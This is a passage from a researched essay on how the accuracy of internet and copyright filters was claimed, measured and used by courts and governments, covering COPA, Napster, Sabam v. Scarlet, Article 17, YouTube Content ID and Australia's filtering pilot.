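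To show that such checks would work, the House Commerce Committee cited *Sable v. FCC*, a 1989 Supreme Court decision about "dial-a-porn", recorded sexual messages that people paid to hear by telephone. The committee wrote in its report that the Court had found the telephone checks effective against most juveniles, and quoted the justices as saying that the checks "would be extremely effective". Reed (2007), the judge who tried the COPA case, *American Civil Liberties Union v. Gonzales*, compared the quotation with the original. The justices' sentence began "For all we know from this record", and the next one began "If this is the case". They were explaining that Congress could not ban the messages outright because it had no evidence that the checks, which were less restrictive, would fail. The Court also said that Congress had no evidence that the checks would succeed.

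By leaving out the opening words, the committee turned a statement that nobody knew whether the checks worked into a finding that they did. The committee had some support, since the FCC had studied the telephone checks at length and judged them satisfactory, and a court of appeals had agreed. But the Supreme Court had made no such finding, and the evidence concerned telephones. On 5 October 1998, sixteen days before COPA became law, the Justice Department wrote to the committee that the law's effect on what children could reach was uncertain, because they could still find pornography on overseas sites and in online discussion groups. The department then had to defend the law in court for ten years.

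### The missing evidence in *Ashcroft v. ACLU*

The ACLU and a group of web publishers challenged COPA the day after it was signed, and in February 1999 the trial court suspended the law until a full trial. The court noted that nobody had given it evidence of how often filters blocked too much or too little. After several appeals, the US Supreme Court kept the law suspended by five votes to four in *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004).

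Justice Kennedy's majority opinion depended on the government having the burden of proof. The government could not meet that burden just by showing that filters made mistakes, and the ACLU did not have to prove that they worked. Kennedy acknowledged "a serious gap in the evidence" about how well filters worked, and he counted it against the government.

Kennedy could have stopped there, but he also wrote that filters were "likely more effective" than COPA. Most of his reasons concerned the limits of the law. A witness had estimated that 40 per cent of the harmful material came from abroad, where COPA would not apply. The law also did not cover email, and some minors had credit cards they could use to pass the age checks. His evidence about filters themselves came from the Commission on Child Online Protection, which Congress had set up in COPA to compare ways of protecting children. According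 to Kennedy, the Commission had "unambiguously found" that filters were more effective than age checks.

Justice Breyer dissented, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor. Filters already existed when Congress passed COPA, and children were still seeing pornography, so he thought the Court should have compared filters alone with filters plus an age-check law. He also called filtering "faulty" because it let some pornography through, and said that it blocked a great deal of valuable material. It cost about $40, which not every family could afford. It also depended on parents being able to supervise their children, but more than 28 million school-age children had both parents, or their only parent, out at work.

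Breyer had no better measurements than Kennedy. He supported the claim that filters missed pornography by quoting Justice Stevens, who had written of "fundamental defects" in the software when he dissented in the library case a year earlier. Breyer also quoted the ACLU's testimony to Congress in 1998 that filters did not effectively block the sites they were meant to block. Stevens was now in the majority, and wrote separately that filters seemed likely to protect children "as well or better" than COPA. His two opinions are partly consistent, because a filter that a parent installs at home restricts no other adult. Wrongly blocked pages therefore matter less there than in a library, but the software misses the same pornography in both places.

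The Court sent the case back for trial, partly because its information about filters was more than five years old. Breyer wondered what new evidence there could be.

### What the COPA Commission had measured

The Commission had not tested any filters. Its figures were marks out of ten that its members gave to each method. A draft by the COPA Commission (2000) lists the marks that all 15 commissioners gave, and the averages match the four scores that Kennedy cited.

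| Method | Average mark for effectiveness | Lowest and highest marks |
|---|---|---|
| Filters run by internet providers, using lists of sites | 7.4 | 6 and 9 |
| Filters on home computers, using lists of sites | 6.5 | 4 and 9 |
| Age checks with an independently issued ID | 5.9 | 2 and 9 |
| Age checks with a credit card | 5.5 | 2 and 9 |
| Filters that analyse the text of each page | 5.4 | 2 and 10 |

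Kennedy did not mention the last kind of filter, which the commissioners ranked below both forms of age check. The result for home filters was also closer than it appears from the averages. Seven commissioners scored home filters above ID checks, six scored them below, and two scored them the same. Only the filters run by internet providers had a clear lead.

The COPA Commission's *Technologies and Methods* explains that members assumed "a high quality example" of each technology and did not assess particular products. They combined its current effectiveness with its near-term potential, and rated it as one measure used alongside others. The marks therefore did not measure what the Court needed to know. A mark of 7.4 doesn't mean that a filter blocks 74 per cent of pornography, or that it would do better than age checks if it replaced them.

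The COPA Commission got its product information from a questionnaire sent to the companies that made the products. It also heard from witnesses, including David Burt, the library's expert in the Loudoun County case. *Written Testimony of David Burt* (Burt, 2000) reviewed the existing evidence on filters and proposed further study. In September 2000 the Commission's chairman, Donald Telage, told the Associated Press that it would ask Congress for an independent bureau to review filtering software, according to News On 6's *Antismut group readies report* (2000). The commissioners evidently thought independent testing was still needed. Four years later, the Supreme Court treated the commissioners' ratings as confirmation that filters worked better than age checks.

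### The government's study of 2005 and 2006

For the trial, the Justice Department commissioned the kind of measurement that had been missing since 1996. Philip Stark designed the tests and drew the samples, while a team under Paul Mewett at the consultancy CRA International classified the pages and ran the filters. The department used subpoenas to get data from Google, AOL, MSN and Yahoo. Google resisted, and a court ordered it to supply a sample of the pages in its search index but none of its users' queries. *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering*, Stark's account of the work, describes four sources:

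- 50,000 random pages from Google's index in 2006;
- one million random pages from MSN's index in 2005;
- a week of searches on AOL, MSN and Yahoo, about 1.3 billion in all;
- the 685 most popular searches over three months, from a company called Wordtracker.

Mewett's team tried to open about 11,000 of the Google pages and 40,000 of the MSN pages. They also looked at the first ten results for each of the 685 popular searches and for a random sample of the other searches. Of the 68,150 pages, 63,105 worked. The team classified 1,382 of these as adult entertainment and 60,833 as containing no nudity and no reference to sex. The remaining 890 were in between and included pages that showed genitals in an educational or artistic context.

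Stark drew the "clean" pages for the filter tests from the 60,833. This made the classification easy to defend, but it left out pages on sex education and art, which filters had been especially likely to overblock in earlier tests. The study's overblocking rates are therefore weak evidence of how often filters wrongly block such pages.

The team tested 15 configurations, each a product at a particular setting. The table shows six of them, using the results for Google's index to represent both indexes.

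| Configuration | Adult pages blocked: index | Sampled searches | Popular searches | Clean pages blocked: index | Sampled searches | Popular searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Mature Teen | 91.1% | 93.8% | 98.7% | 22.6% | 12.5% | 19.6% |
| CyberSitter Custom | 87.6% | 90.0% | 97.1% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| SafeEyes | 83.8% | 86.3% | 98.0% | 3.3% | 1.9% | 16.5% |
| ContentProtect Custom | 71.7% | 79.6% | 91.9% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 7.8% |
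| Net Nanny Level 2 | 56.0% | 71.9% | 87.4% | 3.3% | 3.7% | 9.5% |
| Norton Default | 39.8% | 57.9% | 90.1% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.8% |

AOL's filter caught the most pornography from every source, even though it was set to "Mature Teen", the least restrictive of AOL's three settings for children. In the indexes it blocked 22 or 23 clean pages for each adult page it blocked, mostly because adult pages were so rare. Of every 10,000 pages in Google's index, about 110 were adult pages. The filter blocked 91.1 per cent of these, or 100 pages, and 22.6 per cent of the other 9,890, or 2,235 pages, a ratio of about 22 clean pages to one adult page.

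SafeEyes, a slightly less thorough filter, did far better on this measure. It caught 84 per cent of the adult pages in Google's index and blocked about three and a half clean pages for each adult page it caught. Switching from SafeEyes to AOL would have blocked eight more adult pages out of 110, but also about 1,900 more clean ones.

All 15 filter configurations caught a larger share of the pornography in popular searches than in the indexes. But 12 of them also blocked a larger share of the clean pages in those searches than in Google's index. The popular searches still had fewer wrong blocks for each correct one, mainly because adult pages were much more common there.

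A search shows a child a list of results, so even one missed page may matter. Stark also reported underblocking by search, presumably the share of searches with adult results in which the filter let at least one adult page through. For AOL this was 15.6 per cent of sampled searches, compared with 6.2 per cent of individual adult pages. For Norton's default setting it was 51.6 per cent of searches.

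### Judge Reed's finding

The trial lasted from 23 October to 20 November 2006. The main witness for filters was Lorrie Cranor, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who had studied them for about ten years. The government's witnesses included a philosopher, Stephen Neale, who testified about the inherent limits of software that classifies pages by their text. The linguist Geoffrey Nunberg had made much the same argument in 2002 on behalf of opponents of library filters.

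In March 2007 Reed struck down COPA. In finding of fact 110, a single sentence based on Cranor's testimony, he wrote that filters "generally block about 95% of sexually explicit material". The finding doesn't specify a product, a setting or a set of pages, and it cites 16 lines of the trial transcript but no study.

As supporting evidence, Reed cited a study for NetAlert and the Australian broadcasting regulator, which had found that AOL's filter blocked close to 100 per cent of pornography and erotica on the setting for children under 12 and about 90 per cent on the one for 13- to 15-year-olds. He also cited the magazine Consumer Reports, which had found that three products blocked nearly every pornographic site it tried, while the worst blocked 88 per cent. He admitted that the magazine's methods might be less rigorous than those of academic studies, but thought its test useful because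 it covered what parents care about.

Stark listed six filtering studies that Cranor had cited. He classed four as convenience samples and listed PC Magazine's sampling method as unknown. The sixth, the NetAlert study, used a quota sample, which takes a set number of cases from each category, and tested at most 30 web pages. Stark was working for the other side, but a sample of 30 is far too small to tell a filter that blocks 95 per cent from one that blocks 85 per cent. If a filter misses 5 per cent of pornographic pages, a test on 30 of them will find no misses about one time in five.

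Reed also cited the COPA Commission and a report by the National Research Council. The council had concluded that filters "can be highly effective" if losing access to large amounts of appropriate material is acceptable. Reed quoted that condition in full in his findings, but in his legal conclusions he wrote only that reliable studies show filters to be "very effective", and cited the report among those studies.

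The government's study partly supported the 95 per cent figure. Reed noted that "the vast majority" of filters blocked at least 95 per cent of adult pages in popular searches, and Stark's figures show that ten of the 15 configurations did. But none reached 95 per cent in either index or in the sampled searches. The median blocking rate for adult pages was 97 per cent in popular searches, 80 per cent in the sampled searches, 82 per cent in Google's index and 74 per cent in MSN's. So 95 per cent was a fair figure for adult pages found through the most popular searches, but too high for sexually explicit material in general.

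Reed said he concentrated on popular pages because people view only a small part of the web often, and because filter companies check the most visited sites, which children are most likely to find. That is a sensible way to estimate what a child will probably encounter. But to decide how much pornography came from abroad, and so lay beyond COPA's reach, he used the indexes, where about half of the adult pages were foreign, compared with about 12 per cent in search results. He called the search figures "not relevant" because they showed only how often searches return such pages. Each choice can be defended, but together they gave the strongest possible case for filters over COPA.

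### Why he rejected the overblocking figures

The judge accepted Mewett's figures for pornography blocked but rejected the figures for clean pages blocked as unreliable, because Mewett had sometimes counted a mistake when the filter was doing what it was set to do. AOL's Mature Teen setting, for example, blocked violent pages as well as sexual ones, and parents could not switch off the blocking of violent pages. Mewett counted it as overblocking when the filter blocked a violent page with no sexual content.

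This is a sound objection to some of the figures. The study cannot show how many of AOL's wrong blocks were mistakes and how many came from its policy on violence. But violence seems unlikely to explain most of them, since AOL blocked more than one in five clean pages drawn at random from the web. The objection also applies much less to filters that let the user choose categories. The products that Mewett's team tested on "custom" settings blocked between 0.4 and 4 per cent of clean pages in the indexes. If those settings were limited to sexual material, as seems likely, Reed could have kept their results and set aside AOL's. The custom results would have supported his conclusion, because they show that a parent could avoid most overblocking by accepting a filter that caught less pornography.

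He did cite the error rates from Finnell's library study without criticism. But the library court had accepted those rates only as minimums, and they measured the share of blocked pages that were blocked wrongly, not the share of clean pages that were blocked.

Reed considered underblocking the more important error because the case was about protecting children, and because a parent who found a harmless site blocked could add it to a list of permitted sites. But this only works for sites the parent already knows about, and as Stevens had pointed out in the library case, people often can't tell what a filter has hidden from them.

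The judge also found that children would have difficulty getting round a filter, because doing so took technical skill. He cited testimony for this, but no test in which children had tried.

### Whether the ruling needed the 95 per cent

The government would probably have lost even if the figure for filters had been much lower than 95 per cent. It had to prove that filters were less effective than COPA, and according to Reed its first difficulty was that nobody had shown how effective COPA would be.

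The trial evidence allows a rough estimate of the most that COPA could have achieved. The law applied only to American sites. The government's expert on payment cards estimated that about 22 per cent of 12- to 17-year-olds had access to a card, and admitted that prepaid cards would raise that figure. The estimate assumes that every American site complied by asking for a card, and that this stopped the other 78 per cent of teenagers. In the two index samples, 44 and 57 per cent of adult pages were American, so COPA would have prevented about 34 to 44 per cent of attempts to open an adult page. In the sampled searches, 88 per cent of adult pages were American, so it would have prevented about 69 per cent.

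The middle-ranked filter blocked 74 to 82 per cent of adult pages in the indexes and 80 per cent in the sampled searches. So an ordinary filter, once installed, did better than COPA could have done even with perfect compliance. Perfect compliance was also unlikely, since the government had brought fewer than 20 prosecutions for obscenity alone between 2000 and 2005 and had told Congress that enforcing COPA would divert resources from more serious crimes. On the sampled searches, the weakest filters did worse than COPA would have done with perfect compliance, but the government had to show that filters in general were worse.

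The effect of filters also depends on how many families use them. On the same rough figures, about 87 per cent of families would have had to use the middle-ranked filter for it to match COPA's best case in the sampled searches. For the pages in the indexes, somewhere between 40 and 60 per cent would have been enough. Reed made findings on the filters' price, their installation time and the satisfaction of AOL's customers, but not on how many homes had one. He followed Kennedy, who had reasoned that Congress could encourage parents to use filters and that courts should not assume parents would fail to act. Breyer had called this kind of argument a "magic solution", because with enough public money almost any alternative can be made to look effective. If the case had a weak point, it was the lack of a figure for use, which more accurate measurement of the software would not have supplied.

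Reed also held that the law was vague, covered far more than commercial pornography, and treated a 16-year-old like a small child. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the ruling in 2008, and in January 2009 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again, so COPA never took effect. The Court did not rule on age checks for pornography sites again until *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* in 2025.

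The finding of 95 per cent also survived. A later reader of the opinion will see a federal judge state it as a general fact about filters, but the best data at the trial supported it only for the results of very popular searches.

### What adolescents see at home

Even a correct figure for the share of pages blocked does not measure how much difference a filter makes to a child. Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash of the University of Oxford studied this in *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018). They analysed an existing survey of families across the European Union, then ran a new one in Britain, for which they published their analysis plan in advance. In both surveys, caregivers reported whether they used a filter, and adolescents reported whether they had recently come across sexual material online.

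The link between having a filter at home and whether a young person had seen such material was inconsistent and too small to matter in practice. Having a filter explained less than half of one per cent of the variation.

These were surveys, not experiments, so they can't rule out that a filter has some effect. Parents may be more likely to install one after their child has seen pornography, which would make filters look less useful than they are. Adolescents may not report everything they see, and caregivers may be wrong about what is running on their home network.

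The result does not contradict the laboratory tests, because those tests measure the share of adult pages a filter blocks, while the survey measures whether a teenager has seen any. A filter on the family computer has no effect on a friend's phone. It can also block nearly every adult page and still let a child see one. Suppose a filter has a 95 per cent chance of blocking each adult page, independently of the others, and a teenager would otherwise come across 30 such pages in a year. The probability that at least one gets through is 79 per cent. A teenager asked only whether they had seen any such material would usually say yes, although the filter had blocked 28 or 29 of the 30 pages.

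## Copyright filters ordered by courts and required by law, 2001 to 2022

In copyright disputes, judges ordered companies to run filters and threatened them with a shutdown or daily fines if the filters failed, whereas judges in the pornography disputes asked whether filters were good enough to justify a law or make one unnecessary. A judge who orders a filter has to decide how well it must work, and should first find out whether it can work that well.

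### Napster and a standard of zero

Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy music from one another's computers. The files stayed on users' machines, but the company ran the index that everyone searched. Record companies sued, and in March 2001 Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal judge in San Francisco, ordered Napster to keep their songs out of the index. *A&M Records v. Napster* (Beezer, 2002), the appeal court's opinion, describes the terms. For each song, the record companies had to supply the artist, the title and at least one file name found on Napster. Napster then had to search its index continually and block every file that contained the song.

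Napster's first filter read only file names. In a compliance report, Napster (2001) described a two-stage check of every file name as a user logged in. Napster later reported that it had excluded about 87,000 artist-title pairs between 16 March and 2 April. That figure measured the length of the blocking list, which users got round by changing the spelling of file names. On 10 April Judge Patel called the results "disgraceful", according to Hits Daily Double, a music trade publication. She reasoned that if users could find a song by searching, Napster could find it too.

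Napster then switched to audio fingerprinting, which compares the sound of a file with known recordings, and suspended file transfers while it installed the new filter. Its figures were much better by the time of a closed hearing on 11 July. Stereophile's *Last Gasp for Napster* reported a blocking rate of 99.4 per cent. Napster's lawyer, Steven Cohen, put the error rate at 0.02 per cent because music industry monitors had found only 174 copyrighted titles among 950,000 files.

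The second figure has the same weakness as Finnell's in the library case, since it is apparently the number of misses divided by everything the filter let through. The 99.4 per cent is presumably recall, though Stereophile did not define it. Both figures could be true. If they described the same files, users offered about 29,000 copies of the listed songs and the filter caught all but 174.

Patel was not satisfied and told the company, "The standard is, to get it down to zero." She kept file transfers off until Napster could meet that standard. Cohen replied that his engineers did not expect ever to reach zero. The record companies' lawyer, Russell Frackman, argued that a single unauthorised song could reach millions of people. He had a point. Any number of users can copy one file left in the index, so the share of files blocked is a poor guide to how much copying the filter prevents. But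 no filter that lets anything through can guarantee zero misses, so Napster could be sure of complying only if it stayed closed.

On appeal, Napster objected to the "zero tolerance" standard. Beezer answered that it covered only songs the record companies had properly listed, and that for those songs Napster had to do "everything feasible". Yet he also upheld the shutdown because the new filter had not stopped infringement of *all* the listed songs. These standards differ, since a company can do everything feasible and still miss some songs. Beezer reconciled them through Patel's finding that Napster could still improve the filter, but he relied on neither of Napster's percentages and set no rate that would have been enough. Napster's figures also did not count any lawful files the filter blocked.

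Even so, Napster's claim about its filter was tested more thoroughly than most. Judge Patel had a technical adviser, held several compliance hearings and heard from opponents who had searched the index themselves, so nobody had to take the filter's performance on trust. She rejected the filter because it was imperfect, and Napster never reopened the free service.

### What the Belgian expert reported

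In June 2004, SABAM, which collects royalties for Belgian authors and composers, sued Tiscali, an internet provider later renamed Scarlet. Scarlet's customers were exchanging music through peer-to-peer programs, which connect users' computers directly, and SABAM wanted a filter to stop them. The filter would have to do far more than Napster's, because Scarlet had no index and songs would have to be picked out of all the traffic its network carried.

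In November 2004, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Brussels Court of First Instance found that customers had infringed copyright but withheld an order because SABAM had not shown that one would work. The court appointed an expert to find out whether filtering was feasible, whether it could stop only the unlawful exchanges, and what it would cost.

In January 2007 the expert reported that, of 11 kinds of tool he had looked at, seven might suit Scarlet, according to OpenNet Initiative's *Belgian ISP appeals anti-piracy injunction mandating filtering* (2007). Six of these blocked all peer-to-peer traffic. Only a fingerprinting product from Audible Magic could pick out particular songs, and SCL's *Turning the Tide on Intermediary Liability* (2007) adds that the expert thought it unsuitable for the volume of traffic an internet provider handles. He concluded that filtering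 "could not be entirely ruled out" despite numerous technical obstacles, according to the summary in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Scarlet Extended SA v Société belge des auteurs, compositeurs et éditeurs SCRL* (2011). Both OpenNet Initiative and SCL describe a comparison of products, and neither mentions a trial on Scarlet's network or any other.

The expert named Audible Magic as the only product of the right kind but doubted that it would cope. Some later accounts say, less accurately, that the expert recommended it. One source for this was Winston Maxwell, a lawyer for Audible Magic, whom Standeford (2007) interviewed about the ruling for *Belgian Court Orders ISPs To Install Filters To Stop P2P Piracy*.

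### The order of June 2007

The court overrode that doubt. According to SCL, it relied on evidence that the social network MySpace and an unnamed Asian internet provider already used the product. OpenNet Initiative also mentions a deal with Microsoft. MySpace's use was weak evidence that the product would work for Scarlet, because MySpace checked files that users uploaded to its own site, which is much easier than filtering an internet provider's traffic. The Asian provider was the relevant comparison, but the court did not know enough about it to tell whether the filter worked there.

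On 29 June 2007 the court gave Scarlet six months to comply, with a fine of €2,500 for each day of delay after that. The order, quoted in French in Verbiest and de Bellefroid's *Filtrage et responsabilité des prestataires techniques de l'internet* (2007), required Scarlet to make it "impossible" for customers to send or receive any music in SABAM's repertoire with peer-to-peer software. Like Patel, the Belgian judge allowed no misses. According to OpenNet Initiative, Audible Magic claimed to cover only a little over 70 per cent of the copyrighted songs shared online. A fingerprinting system can't recognise a song missing from its database, so its filter would probably have let some of the music through.

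Passages of the judgment in McIntyre (2008) show that the court in *Sabam v. Tiscali (Scarlet)* accepted that the filter might also block some authorised exchanges, but did not ask how many. The court accepted the expert's estimate that filtering would cost at most 50 cents per customer per month, or about €2.7 million in total for 150,000 customers over three years. It dismissed "future potential encryption" as speculation, although encryption was already in use and popular programs for BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer system, had offered it since 2006.

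### Why fingerprints work on uploads and fail on a network

An audio fingerprint is a compact description of how a recording sounds. Filtering software cuts the recording into short overlapping slices, measures which frequencies are strongest in each, and turns the pattern into a series of codes. It does the same with an unknown file and looks for a run of matching codes in the same order. Renaming a file or compressing it again leaves most of the codes intact, even though compression changes the file's data. *Filtering the Internet for Copyrighted Content in Europe* (Angelopoulos, 2009) describes the large reference database that the system also uses, to which copyright owners contribute fingerprints of their works.

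A site such as MySpace or YouTube receives the whole file, so it can decode the sound and compare it with known recordings before anyone else sees the file. An internet provider handles packets, usually of no more than about 1,500 bytes, which is less than a tenth of a second of a song compressed at 128 kilobits a second. BitTorrent also splits files into pieces, which a user may collect from many other people in no fixed order. To recognise a song, the provider's equipment must work out which packets belong together and rebuild enough of the file to decode it, for thousands of customers at once, without slowing the network.

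Fingerprinting doesn't work on encrypted traffic. The two computers scramble the data with a key that the provider doesn't have, so the provider can't decode the packets into sound, even with a bigger database or a faster computer. Fingerprinting can therefore have high recall on uploads and almost none on encrypted traffic, and a court can't infer its accuracy on encrypted traffic from a vendor's figure for uploads.

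### What survived in October 2008

Scarlet first tried to comply by slowing peer-to-peer traffic with equipment from Cisco, but customers complained and the copying continued, according to TorrentFreak's *ISP* (2008), a report on a hearing that September. It then tried Audible Magic's product. Horten, who read the later decision, writes in *Belgian court verdict* (2008) that Audible Magic withdrew in April 2008 because its technology was incompatible with Scarlet's network.

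Scarlet also checked the claims about Audible Magic's other customers. During the 2007 case, the court had heard that Audible Magic had filtered for Verizon, a large American provider, and for the Asian company. Verizon told Scarlet that it had no such deal, and Audible Magic would not name the Asian company. TorrentFreak quotes SABAM's lawyer as conceding, "We have misled the court", but adding that SABAM had acted in good faith because it had followed the expert's choice of product. That defence is weak given the expert's reservations. But the court had also received those reservations, and asking Verizon before the ruling would have exposed the false claim.

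Reports of the court's decision in October 2008 conflict. The Register's *Belgian judge reverses moon-on-stick music copyright ruling* (2008) reported that the judge had reversed the order. A week later, The Register's *Music royalties group pooh-poohs Belgian P2P appeal reports* (2008) reported SABAM's reply that the court had only delayed the fines. Pinsent Masons' *Belgian ISP wins reprieve in copyright infringement filtering case* (2008), a law firm's report that its editors corrected after publication, supports SABAM, as does Angelopoulos, who gives the best legal account. Scarlet had shown that the product was technically unworkable, so the court gave Scarlet until the end of the month, but held that the company could reasonably be expected to try harder.

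The order to filter therefore survived, although the court no longer had any evidence that anyone could comply with it. The court cancelled the fines that had built up since January, nearly €750,000 according to Scarlet's lawyers, Crowell & Moring (2008), but new fines were to run from 1 November. One of those lawyers said the court had decided that it was "badly informed" in 2007 about the technology on the market. Horten reports that Scarlet was quoted €900,000 for equipment to control peer-to-peer traffic for 15,000 users. That equipment would not have recognised songs. If the number of users is right, it would have cost €60 per user, compared with the €18 over three years that the court had called affordable.

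### A ruling that did not depend on accuracy

Scarlet's appeal could have led to a proper test of whether filtering worked. But in January 2010 the Brussels Court of Appeal decided to settle first whether European law allowed such an order, and referred that question to the EU's Court of Justice.

In November 2011 the Court of Justice ruled that EU law did not allow the order, which would have required Scarlet to examine all its customers' traffic indefinitely and at its own expense. EU law forbids governments and courts to impose a general duty to monitor. The judges held that the order also failed to balance copyright against Scarlet's freedom to run its business and its customers' rights to data protection and information. Most of these objections would have applied even if the filter had been perfectly accurate.

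The judges mentioned accuracy only in connection with freedom of information. They wrote that the system "might not distinguish adequately" between lawful and unlawful material, as quoted in TechRadar's *European court rules that ISPs can't filter web content*. They had no error rate and did not claim to have one. Angelopoulos (2012), summarizing the ruling in *Court of Justice of the European Union*, wrote that filtering systems "cannot adequately distinguish" the two, which presents a possible fault as an established one and this time overstates the case against the filter.

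### Article 17 and the tools legislators had in mind

The European Commission had meanwhile turned to sites that host uploads, where fingerprinting does work. Its September 2016 proposal for a new copyright directive gave "effective content recognition technologies" as an example of what such sites should use. The accompanying impact assessment described these tools as already widely used and put the price of audio fingerprinting for a small service at €400 a month or more. Neither wide use nor a low price shows how often the tools make mistakes, though both made the proposal look practical.

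Two figures used in public debate also came without a test that outsiders could repeat, and both were from organisations with a stake in the law. Google said in 2016 that Content ID, YouTube's fingerprinting system, handled 98 per cent of copyright management on the site. This was the share of copyright claims made through the system instead of through notices sent by hand, and it did not measure how much music Content ID missed. IFPI, the record industry's international body, said that record companies estimated that Content ID missed 20 to 40 per cent of recordings.

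The final text of the directive, adopted in April 2019, no longer mentioned recognition technology. Under Article 17, a site that hosts large amounts of users' uploads is liable for infringing copies unless it makes "best efforts" to get a licence and to keep out works that copyright owners have identified. Shortly before the vote, the European Parliament told the public that the directive did not require upload filters, but acknowledged that large platforms might end up using them.

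Poland asked the Court of Justice to strike down the filtering duty. In *Poland v. Parliament*, decided in April 2022, the judges found that large sites would in practice have to use automatic filters. At the hearing, neither the EU institutions nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative.

The Court still upheld Article 17, but with conditions. It repeated its 2011 wording and gave it more weight, holding that a filter that might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads would be incompatible with freedom of expression. The directive forbids blocking lawful uploads, including quotation, criticism and parody, and the Court treated this as a result that had to be achieved. It added that a site cannot be required to block material if it would have to make its own legal assessment to know that the material was unlawful.

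No filter could meet the condition if it meant making no mistakes. Fingerprinting is particularly ill-suited to it, because a match shows only that an upload contains a certain recording, which a parody or a review may use lawfully. (Output filters on AI models, which courts considered later, have a similar limit when they look for matches with protected text.) The Commission had acknowledged in guidance of June 2021 that no existing technology could distinguish lawful from unlawful uses to the standard the law requires. The condition makes more sense as a limit on what sites must block automatically. A match is enough to show that an upload of an entire film is almost certainly infringing, but a person needs to look at a review that includes 20 seconds of the film.

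Germany passed a rule of this kind into law in 2021. Sites must presume that an upload is lawful if it uses no more than 15 seconds of a film or sound recording, the clip is less than half of the work, the uploader has combined it with other material, and the use earns little or no money. Software can reliably measure a clip's length, but length alone does not determine whether the clip infringes copyright. The Court of Justice did not set a numerical limit, and it had no tests of how filters perform on parodies or quotations.

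### What YouTube's disputes can show

The largest set of figures on such mistakes comes from YouTube, which published its first copyright transparency report in December 2021, more than two years after the directive passed. In the first half of that year, copyright owners made about 722 million claims through Content ID, nearly all automatically. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million, or 0.5 per cent, and 60 per cent of those disputes ended in the uploader's favour.

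Over six months, some 2.2 million claims, or 0.3 per cent of the total, therefore failed when challenged. YouTube could use that figure to present the system as more than 99 per cent correct only by assuming that every undisputed claim was right. Many uploaders may not dispute a wrong claim because they do not know that the law allows their use, do not care, or fear a penalty if they lose. If only one in ten wrongly claimed uploads led to a successful dispute, about 22 million claims, or 3 per cent, were wrong. The low number of unblocking requests at the Greenville library was misleading for the same reason.

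The 2.2 million figure could also overstate the number of mistaken claims. An uploader wins if the claimant drops the claim or fails to answer within 30 days, so some of those claims may have been valid. In most disputes, no court or other neutral body decides who was right.

Even a perfect count of wrong claims would measure only the precision of Content ID, not its recall or its overblocking rate. For over 90 per cent of claims, the copyright owner leaves the video up and takes the advertising revenue, which an uploader may tolerate more readily than a removal. The dispute rate for all claims is therefore a poor guide to how often sites block lawful uploads, which *Poland v. Parliament* requires them to avoid. A better measurement would take a random sample of blocked uploads, including those nobody had disputed, and have independent lawyers judge each one.

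## Accuracy figures from governments, platforms and a carmaker, 2008 to 2021

YouTube's dispute rate was a real count, but it could easily be mistaken for a measure of accuracy. In the same period, ministers in Australia and Britain, Facebook, and the American road safety regulator also published figures suggesting that an automated system worked well. Most of these figures measured something real, but it was usually narrower than the audience supposed.

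### A national filter for Australia

The Australian Labor Party came to power in 2007 after promising to make every internet provider filter its customers' connections. In a laboratory test in 2008, filters missed 2 to 13 per cent of the material they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 1.3 to 7.8 per cent of harmless pages, according to *Green light for internet filter plans* (rene, 2009), a post to a technology mailing list. Electronic Frontiers Australia, which campaigns against online censorship, said the filters wrongly blocked 4 per cent on average and thought this far too high. The communications minister, Stephen Conroy, went ahead with a live pilot, which the testing company Enex TestLab ran with nine providers.

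On 15 December 2009 Conroy released Enex's report and announced a law to make all providers block overseas material rated "Refused Classification" (RC), which includes child abuse images, sexual violence and detailed instruction in crime. In the speech, printed as *Conroy's filtering announcement speech in full* (2009), he said that providers could filter "a defined list of URLs" with 100 per cent accuracy and a negligible effect on speed. His press statement made the broader claim that "blocking RC-rated material can be done with 100% accuracy", as Richards (2009) quoted it in *Conroy announcement on filtering*, a message to other network engineers.

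Enex's results supported the speech but not the press statement. *Government ignores Enex warning on over-blocking* (iTnews) and *Mandatory ISP-Level Filtering report released* (Lohman, 2009) give the main findings.

| What Enex examined | Result |
|---|---|
| The blacklist of the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), nine providers | All addresses blocked, after adjustments |
| Enex's own list of adult, gambling and similar pages, six providers | 78.8–84.65% blocked |
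| Harmless pages chosen to confuse filters, six providers | 2.44–3.37% blocked |
| Chat rooms, instant messaging and peer-to-peer programs | Filters not effective |
| Deliberate circumvention | Possible for a "technically competent user" |

A perfect score is unsurprising when a filter only has to match addresses against a list that has loaded properly. The test was still worth running because several filters could not at first load the whole blacklist, and some failed on addresses containing spaces, colons or question marks until the suppliers fixed the problem. Telstra, Australia's biggest telephone company, also blocked all 10,000 addresses in a separate test on a copy of its network.

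But the test could not show how much of all RC material was on the list. ACMA's blacklist held 1,175 addresses at the end of September 2009, according to Crikey's *Internet filters can block ACMA's blacklist so what* (2009). Only 54 per cent of them were RC material, and a third of those, about 210 addresses, concerned child sexual abuse. Most of the others were X-rated pornography, which the compulsory filter would not cover. The law would also have used a different list. The Australian Government's *Mandatory internet service provider (ISP) filtering* (2009), a consultation paper released with the announcement, describes an "RC content list" that officials would compile from public complaints and overseas agencies' lists. The filters would presumably have blocked the addresses on the new list just as well, but how much of all RC material it would contain was unknown.

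Enex withheld the addresses of the adult and gambling pages from the suppliers, so that test better shows how the filters handled material that nobody had listed for them. They missed 15 to 21 per cent of the pages. Enex called this an improvement on its earlier tests, though the filters tested in 2008 missed only 2 to 13 per cent. As rene pointed out, one supplier's remarks to the press implied that all six providers had used its product. If so, the narrow range of results is weak evidence about filters in general.

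Enex regarded overblocking rates under 2 per cent as low and considered this one high. The harmless pages included references to sperm whales and robin redbreasts, so the filters would probably have done better on ordinary pages. The government did not plan to require this wider filtering, but offered grants to providers that sold it as an option.

Nobody in the pilot measured how many people could get round a filter. Telstra left circumvention out of its own test because it assumed a competent user could do it. Since people looking for child abuse images had the most reason to learn how, the filter would mainly have prevented accidental exposure. Crikey noted that Conroy spoke of reducing the risk that Australians would be "inadvertently exposed".

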